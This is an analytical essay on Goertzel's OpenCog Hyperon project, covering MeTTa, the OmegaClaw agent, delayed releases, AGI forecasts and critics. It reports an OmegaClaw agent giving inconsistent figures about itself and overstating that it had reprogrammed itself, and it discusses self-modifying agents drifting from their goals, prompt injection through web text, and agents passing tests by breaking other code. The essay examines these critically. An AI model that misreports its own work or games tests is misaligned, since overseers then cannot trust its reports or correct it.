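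The attraction is that logic and learning would work on the same memory, with no delay for moving data between two systems. A rule could inspect or change part of a network much as it does a stored fact. But neural networks owe much of their speed to graphics chips that multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and storing the numbers in a tree breaks up those blocks. The slower arithmetic could easily cancel out any time saved on moving data.

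QuantiMORK still appears to be a design. In 2026 Goertzel still listed trained connections between an LLM's activations and the Atomspace among the things his agents lacked. He is also working on a separate framework, FabricPC, for training networks by predictive coding instead of backpropagation, the standard method. He hopes it will let an LLM adjust its weights while it is in use, which would directly address his complaint about frozen models.

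PRIMUS is the cognitive architecture meant to bring all this together. It has two main loops. One pursues goals, using motives generated by a system called MetaMo. The other runs in the background, where it searches for patterns in what the system already knows and improves its predictions. An agent planning an experiment might use the goal loop to choose its next step, while the background loop detected that the agent's cost estimates were repeatedly too low. Logic, evolutionary program learning, attention and predictive coding would all contribute through shared memory, as OpenCog's methods were meant to.

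### OmegaClaw and HyperClaw

OmegaClaw is a much smaller system that people can already use. It began when Goertzel saw OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses an LLM to operate a computer, and thought its code was a mess. He challenged Hammer, the developer of PeTTa, to write something similar in MeTTa, and the core took about 200 lines.

The agent runs in a continuous loop of receiving messages, selecting skills such as a web search, and acting. The LLM handles the conversation. A guide on Fetch.ai's developer site, *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, lists three kinds of memory: working memory, long-term memory and an Atomspace. The Atomspace can hold explicit statements about what the agent did, why, and how it has changed its own code. Logic engines can draw conclusions from these statements.

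Goertzel told Shapira that this gives OmegaClaw better memory, better reasoning and a stronger sense of itself than OpenClaw, whose memory relies on embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts). But OmegaClaw's installation instructions also include choosing an embedding model for its memory, so the two agents differ less than this comparison suggests.

Goertzel conceded that the improvement was "not something that shows up on benchmarks at the moment necessarily". The obvious test would be to run the same LLM on the same tasks with the same tools, once with the Atomspace and once without. His evidence is instead how the agent seems to people who talk to it, but LLMs are very good at seeming to have a personality.

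HyperClaw, which Goertzel proposed in February 2026, would coordinate many such components. Video Highlight's *Hyperclaw*, a summary of his video on the proposal, describes three parts. Context Frames store a task's state so that it isn't only in one model's prompt. Module Spaces give LLMs, logic engines and other tools a common interface. MeTTa rules determine which modules get attention, from moment to moment and over the longer term. The first version would automate research that uses several LLMs, for example in finance, and the second would become part of PRIMUS. By the summer Goertzel was describing OmegaClaw itself in terms of Module Spaces and Context Frames.

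### The honesty experiment

Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* gives the most detailed account of OmegaClaw at work. He had been discussing honesty with an OmegaClaw agent named Max Botnick, and used several LLMs to write a 30-page mathematical paper on when honesty benefits an intelligent system. Max objected that a system cannot correct contradictions it cannot detect, and that beliefs kept in separate compartments can each look fine on their own. As evidence, Max cited an earlier check of its own beliefs.

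Goertzel agreed and added a theorem about scheduled audits that compare the compartments. It limits a system's total dishonesty to at most a fraction whose denominator is λθ − B, where λ is the penalty for dishonesty, θ is the share of hidden contradictions that the audits expose, and B reflects the cost of repairs. The limit only works if λθ is larger than B. When θ is zero, no penalty is large enough, which was Max's point.

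It was a good objection, and Goertzel was impressed that the agent had tied it to its own past. But the agent's figures are inconsistent. Max first reported that five of its seven beliefs had been inflated and that only a colleague's challenge had exposed this. Later it said the colleague had caught two of the seven, and gave θ as 0.286, or two sevenths. Since θ is a share of the contradictions, it should be two fifths if the colleague caught two of five, and one if he caught them all. Goertzel does not mention the mismatch, though an LLM can produce plausible but unfounded figures about itself, as it can about other subjects.

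The article's subtitle also says that the agent "Reprogrammed Itself Accordingly". When Goertzel asked a few days later, Max replied that it had built the audit code but the pieces "aren't running in my continuous loop". Max did return to a subject after several days and connect it with earlier events, which is useful, but an ordinary LLM with a searchable log of its conversations might have done the same.

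### Agents that build their successors

At a conference in San Francisco in the summer of 2026, Goertzel met many people who were asking groups of AI agents to turn his papers into code and combine the results into an AGI. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (recursive self-improvement toward artificial superintelligence), Goertzel (2026) thinks the idea is promising but the method is wrong. A component that works in a small test usually needs a lot of adjustment before it works in a real system, and making those adjustments for dozens of components at once is intractable.

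He proposes adding one mechanism at a time. A group of OmegaClaw agents takes a set of tests to establish a baseline. The agents then pick a mechanism from a paper, write the code, and compare the new version with the old one under the same conditions. After some tuning, they keep the mechanism, set it aside or reject it, and move on to the next. People would mostly answer questions when the agents got stuck, and decide the project's direction and values.

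If intelligence comes from cognitive synergy, as Goertzel's theory holds, a step-by-step process could discard something essential, because twenty mechanisms might work well together when any nineteen do not. He replies that a good component should improve at least some scores on its own, even if its full value appears later. Slow deliberation, for instance, would help with hard problems while making some quick responses worse.

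That is plausible for deliberation, but it is an assumption about the rest. He also suggests testing mechanisms in every combination to see which ones help each other. Testing three mechanisms takes only eight versions of the system, but testing twenty would take more than a million, so the agents would have to guess which combinations to try.

The tests did not exist yet when Goertzel wrote. He and his colleagues had sketched ten environments, including a maze, a simulated science laboratory and a set of mathematical problems, and he wanted the agents to build these too. The team would first run simple programs and deliberately bad agents on the tests to catch any with easy shortcuts. A code-repair agent that passed the visible tests by breaking something else should score badly. Goertzel also says that "one impressive demonstration" would not count as progress, which rules out the conversation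 with Max.

Goertzel calls the whole plan a hypothesis that "remains to be demonstrated" and says it could stall if AI coding proves too brittle. The plan also depends heavily on LLMs, since they provide much of OmegaClaw's capability. He wants to move control step by step from the LLM to the Atomspace. For now, the LLM has a much more central role in his system than the 2023 overview recommended.

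### Would its goals survive?

Shapira's main objection to self-modifying AI is that an AI that seems friendly might write a successor without the properties its builders thought they had given it. By then the successor could be superintelligent, and it would be too late to correct the mistake.

Goertzel told Shapira that he had spent much of the previous year on the mathematics of this problem. He had convinced himself that a beneficial superintelligence could, with high probability, keep its goals, because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He could not prove the same for a system barely at the human level, which is much less able to model itself and the world. His result therefore gives little assurance about the stage at which Shapira thinks things could go wrong, and Goertzel said that the period between AGI and superintelligence worries him most too.

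Goertzel made his comparison with parenting in response to a related challenge, that it is hard to put care for others at the centre of an AI's goals. He said that raising a child to be warm and compassionate is "not that hard", and that he seemed to have managed it with his three adult children. Shapira replied that it is difficult to tell how much of their compassion was built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion was built in, and said that developers would have to give an AI an equivalent by building a system with real motivations that can understand itself and others and has compassion among its top goals. People would then bring it up by working with it on useful things.

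This concedes most of Shapira's point. AI developers have to design the capacity for compassion, which parents don't. Children can't rewrite their own brains, so parenting tells us little about whether values survive that kind of change. The upbringing might also have to be short, because Goertzel expects an AGI to go well beyond human ability within six to twelve months. He hopes a well-made AGI would upgrade itself cautiously, but he also fears an arms race in which caution would be too risky for any AGI.

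OmegaClaw has already had small problems of this kind. It sometimes misunderstood what a user wanted, and it occasionally changed its own code so badly that it stopped working. The developers responded by having it try changes on a copy of itself first. That should catch changes that break the agent, but it may miss a shift in the agent's goals, because the agent could still run well. When Goertzel spoke to Shapira, OmegaClaw did not yet have the goal system that Goertzel was counting on to make it beneficial.

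Its internet access adds another risk. ASI Alliance warns that malicious text the agent reads could influence its behaviour, and OmegaClaw can modify its own operating logic. The instructions strongly advise users to run it in isolation with as few permissions as possible. But Goertzel finds this kind of agent much less interesting when isolated, because much of its value comes from going online to find new premises for its reasoning.

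## What was promised, what has been delivered, and how is it judged?

In March 2023, Ivan V. asked the project's mailing list, in *OpenCog Hyperon status?*, when Hyperon would be available for testing. Goertzel replied that the first alpha versions of the MeTTa interpreter and the Distributed Atomspace would come out "any month now". An alpha is an early release for testing, usually with missing features and many bugs.

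In October 2023, that year's overview gave the alpha's release date as around the end of March 2024. How late the alpha was depends on what counts as one. A usable interpreter was public by September 2024, when nworb999 (2024), in *Performance + Partitioning of Spaces Question*, asked the developers whether it would suit a conversational AI application. The release called Hyperon Alpha 1 came in November 2025. After that release, PyPI, which distributes Python software, still described Hyperon as being at an "active pre-alpha stage". That description may be out of date, because TrueAGI's *hyperon-experimental*, the page for the interpreter's code, had the same wording in January 2025.

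The table sets some of the developers' expectations beside what followed. The details of numbered releases come from TrueAGI's notes on the interpreter.

| Date | Who | What they expected | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Goertzel, replying to Ivan V. | First alphas "any month now" | The team had preliminary versions in October 2023 and set a new date |
| July 2023 | Goertzel, replying to Vepstas | An alpha of MeTTa running on Rholang by the end of August | In November 2025, ASI Alliance still described MeTTa as its blockchain's future contract language |
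| October 2023 | Goertzel and colleagues | Alpha around the end of March 2024 | Usable interpreter by September 2024, "Alpha 1" in November 2025 |
| October 2023 | Goertzel and colleagues | Full tools and documentation "fairly soon" | Release 0.2.10 added a language specification and library guide in February 2026 |
| September 2024 | Senna, replying to nworb999 | A reasonably stable programming interface for DAS by the end of the year | The interpreter moved to DAS 1.0.0 in release 0.2.9, the last one before February 2026 |

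### What the releases contained

The ASI Alliance promoted Alpha 1 and its new blockchain as a way for anyone to start building "connected, human-like AI", but its announcement has no measurements to support this. In the same text, Goertzel more modestly describes the framework as a place where researchers can experiment with neural networks, logic, evolutionary learning and other methods. Alpha 1 was a set of tools for working towards AGI, and the alliance did not present it as an early AGI.

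Goertzel also said that the team now had "extremely fast and scalable versions" of the Atomspace and MeTTa. Further down, ASI Alliance limited this claim to "sparse, pattern-heavy tasks" and left denser tasks to later modules. In a sparse task, each step touches only a few connections in a large graph, as in a search for everyone who knows Tom. Multiplying the arrays of numbers in a neural network is dense work, so the plan to put a network's weights inside the Atomspace probably depends on those later modules.

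TrueAGI's notes are more informative about the interpreter. In September 2024 Bogdanov told nworb999 that he was working on a more compact way to hold Atoms in memory, and release 0.2.3 included one, along with support for Windows. Since release 0.2.2, when a program removes an Atom that it has stored twice, the interpreter removes one copy and keeps the other, which fits the multiset definition that Meredith and colleagues use. Release 0.2.6 added a "very initial" connection to MORK.

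This is the ordinary work of turning a prototype into a language other people can use, and one developer, Bogdanov, did much of it. He made 16 of the 18 changes in release 0.2.10, which PyPI still listed as current in late October 2026, more than eight months after it came out. Work on Hyperon continued elsewhere, with Hammer and others busy on OmegaClaw, but people who installed the official package got none of that work.

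### When does Goertzel expect AGI?

Goertzel's forecasts are mostly about when anyone will build AGI, so they are a poor guide to Hyperon's schedule. Around 2007 he gave a few talks called "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". When Shapira suggested that this was a decade too early, Goertzel answered that the species had not really tried. He said the people who controlled the money held back until ChatGPT impressed them. The title does make the forecast conditional on trying, but nobody can say how much trying would have been enough, so the forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong.

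In October 2023, Goertzel and colleagues saw an opportunity to reach human-level AGI in "3-10 years", or between late 2026 and late 2033. They thought it "at least plausible" that a large Hyperon system could reach it by learning in a suitable range of applications. This was the closest they came to giving a date for Hyperon itself. They also wrote that their systems still lacked many aspects of intelligence found in ordinary one-year-olds.

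Four months later, in a speech in Panama, Goertzel narrowed the range to three to eight years. Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* reported that he thought the first AGI, built by anyone, would most likely arrive in 2029 or 2030 but could arrive in 2027. As evidence, he cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil's extrapolations, the recent progress of LLMs, and his own work on Hyperon. He also said that he could be wrong, and that AGI might need a quantum computer with a million qubits.

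In a January 2026 article for the trade magazine Electronic Specifier, *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*, his best guess was 2027-28, again for AGI by any route. He named Hyperon as one candidate, alongside Yann LeCun's work on AI that models the world, and said many others were working less publicly. Later that year he told Shapira that 2029 was still a good estimate, though it might be 2027 or 2032.

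Since 2023, Hyperon's release dates have slipped, but Goertzel's best guess for when AGI will arrive has stayed between 2027 and 2030. This consistency has little to do with Hyperon. Goertzel has largely kept to the 2029 date that Kurzweil published in 2005, which was based on when computers would match the processing power of a brain. If another laboratory built AGI in 2029, Goertzel would be right even if Hyperon had contributed nothing.

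Goertzel expects his own group to succeed first. Shapira asked whether he would speed up AI research if every group's breakthroughs came twice as fast. Goertzel said yes, because "I think I can get there before these guys anyway", but he did not explain why he thought so.

It may also be hard to tell whether the 2029 forecast came true. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society objected that neither had specified a definition or a test, and added that no test is generally accepted. Goertzel once defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, but he has since concluded that a crisp definition isn't necessary. Without one, he and his critics could disagree in 2029 about whether the same machine fulfilled the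 forecast.

### Evidence of what Hyperon can do

The AGI Society's review of GPT-6 Astra illustrates the evidence available for a leading AI model. Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software, and it finished 96 percent of the test's levels in fewer actions than the median human. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI. OpenAI also reported 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Goertzel leads the AGI Society, so it has little reason to flatter an approach that competes with Hyperon.

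The Alpha 1 announcement contains nothing comparable. Hammer's timings of PeTTa and Senna's trial of DAS concern speed and storage, which don't show how well a system reasons. When nworb999 asked for benchmarks on large datasets or games, Bogdanov could point only to a couple of tests that were "more microbenchmarks really", which time small operations in isolation. He hoped to have something more solid once his new store was finished.

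Hyperon is a platform for building AI systems, so it is fairer to judge it by what people have built on it than by scores like Astra's. In 2023 the team had several projects under way.

The most developed application was in biology. Rejuve Biotech, a company in the SingularityNET group, studies fruit flies that live five to eight times longer than normal. The team wanted to use PLN, OpenCog's logic for uncertain statements, to work out which of the flies' advantages might carry over to humans. A logic engine could be a good choice because there is too little data to train a neural network in the usual way. By October 2023, according to Goertzel and colleagues, Rejuve was already using Hyperon for parts of its data analysis, but they do not describe a biological finding from that work.

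The first difficulty was the size of the data. FlyBase, a public database of fruit-fly genetics, has 460 million rows. In the discussion Ivan V. started, Michael Duncan, who leads Rejuve's AI work, reported that SingularityNET's import was too large for the machines available. Vepstas replied that loading the data into the old Atomspace took about 2.6 Atoms per row and 570 bytes per Atom. That comes to about 1.2 billion Atoms and 680 gigabytes of memory. Senna's DAS prototype later held 300 million Atoms, about a quarter as many, although the two systems may divide the same data into Atoms differently.

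The Grace eldercare robot was closer to a finished product, but in 2023 it ran on LLMs, other neural networks and OpenCog Classic, and the team was still moving it to Hyperon. A newer project, Mind Children, planned to use Hyperon from the start in robots about a metre tall.

A third project was an assistant that would play Minecraft. In March 2023 Goertzel expected to begin applying Hyperon to groups of cooperating Minecraft agents that summer or early autumn. By October a Minecraft assistant was one of several ideas under consideration for the alpha. The project did produce some code. TrueAGI later moved a set of "legacy" Minecraft tests from the interpreter to a collection of examples, and the label suggests that the work was no longer central.

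In May 2024 SingularityNET turned to learning from experience more generally. Coindar's *SingularityNET to Hold Live Stream on YouTube on May 7th*, a notice on a cryptocurrency events site, announced talks on bringing three existing systems into Hyperon: NARS, a reasoning system that predates Hyperon; AIRIS, which learns about cause and effect; and ROCCA, an agent Geisweiller had worked on for OpenCog. Cognitive synergy requires a shared platform, but moving the systems onto one does not show that they solve more problems together than apart.

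The exchange with nworb999 shows how Hyperon looked as a product to an outsider. The developer wanted to store facts about games and conversations, perhaps for 100,000 users, and asked how to keep each user's data separate. Bogdanov replied with a short MeTTa program that gave every user an Atomspace inside a main one, but the interpreter could not yet save such nested Atomspaces to disk without extra code. DAS might have handled the storage, but Senna warned that its programming interface was "very unstable". The developers helped quickly and generously, and Vandervorst offered to work through the queries with MORK, but a company with 100,000 customers would still have had good reason to wait.

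The team hoped to build a "sizable active" developer community after the alpha, but the available figures for participation look small. The notes for releases 0.2.1 to 0.2.10 list four first-time contributors, and in March 2026 Hyperon's forum had two topics in its general category and two about DAS. These figures are only a rough guide because they leave out chat channels and separate projects such as PeTTa.

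Goertzel presented Hyperon in *OpenCog Hyperon: A Practical Path to Beneficial AGI and ASI*, a paper for a 2025 conference in Reykjavik. The AGI Society runs that conference series, and Matthew Iklé, one of Hyperon's main creators, co-edited the proceedings. Acceptance there is a weaker outside check than acceptance by editors with no stake in the project, though such overlap is often found in small fields.

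### The critics and the replies

Vepstas has the most informed objection. In 2023 he proposed running MeTTa on top of the old Atomspace, which his team had already debugged and tuned. He told Goertzel that this would give Hyperon a "huge performance boost" and let it handle far larger datasets at once. The developers could keep working on their new engine, with his version as a fallback. He raised the idea several times before he got an answer.

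Goertzel granted that Vepstas's version had some short-term advantages, but preferred to put the effort into the new Atomspace in Rust and Meredith's work on Rholang. Hammer later measured the Rust interpreter as hundreds of times slower than PeTTa, which, like Vepstas's version, runs on an older, well-tuned engine. This gives Vepstas some support, but he never showed that his version would have done as well. In March 2023 it had "exactly one example", and he hoped that a volunteer would port the rest.

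Vepstas also listed OpenCog's abandoned parts under the heading "Fossils" and tried to write a post-mortem for each one, covering the idea, what went wrong and what others might learn. The list includes PLN, most of MOSES and the attention system, three of the methods that cognitive synergy was supposed to combine. Development of all three on the old platform had therefore ended before Hyperon's first alpha, and the new team had to rebuild them before it could test the theory behind the project.

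This strengthens the complaint that Goertzel keeps starting over. Webmind, Novamente, OpenCog Classic and Hyperon have followed one another since the late 1990s, and MeTTa already has several engines. Each restart may have had good technical reasons, but it also delays judgment of the project, because the old system's shortcomings no longer count against the new one, which isn't ready to be judged.

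The NESS's *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024), an essay by a self-described non-expert, also responds sceptically to the Panama speech. The writer gives little weight to Kurzweil's curves or the recent progress of LLMs, because technologies often hit obstacles, as with airliners, which have not become faster in 50 years. He finds Hyperon the most convincing evidence, and thinks that connecting many specialised systems is viable and resembles how the brain works. But he calls it a "huge leap" to expect AGI from this within a few years, since the result might be "a bunch of narrow AIs working in parallel".

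His own guess of 20 to 30 years already looks too long after the progress of the past two years. But that progress came from LLMs and the software around them, so it doesn't address his doubt about Hyperon.

The forecasts may also serve to sell tokens, since exciting news about AGI can raise the price of SingularityNET's tokens. The alliance announced Alpha 1 together with its blockchain, in a text that promoted both. This is a good reason to discount the publicity, but token sales are unlikely to explain Goertzel's optimism, because he was giving talks about reaching AGI in ten years a decade before SingularityNET sold its first token.

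The project's defenders can point to its small budget. The companies behind leading LLMs spend enormous sums on computers and staff, while OpenCog's developer page said in 2024 that its commercial projects "don't pay the bills". That page mainly represents Vepstas's side of the project, but Goertzel has also joked that Hyperon would be far better funded if he had thought of inventing Bitcoin. A small budget is a fair excuse for slow progress and the lack of a giant trained model, but a weaker one for missing tests, because a small team can compare a program with and without one component on a few dozen problems.

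They can also say that the infrastructure had to come first. Geisweiller's experiments with PLN had been painfully slow on the old system, and FlyBase had been too big for the team's machines, so some of the research did have to wait. But not every plan from 2023 did. One proposed demonstration attached a memory that a program could rewrite to an LLM for controlling robots, and a modest Atomspace would have been enough to find out whether that helped.

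The best reply is that Hyperon could be worth having even if Goertzel is wrong about AGI. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that named software systems tend to matter less than they appear to, and that many of Hyperon's algorithms and mathematical ideas have value outside it. PeTTa already works as a language for mixing logic with ordinary programming. Whether or not AGI arrives by 2029, researchers can judge PeTTa by whether it helps them write better programs.
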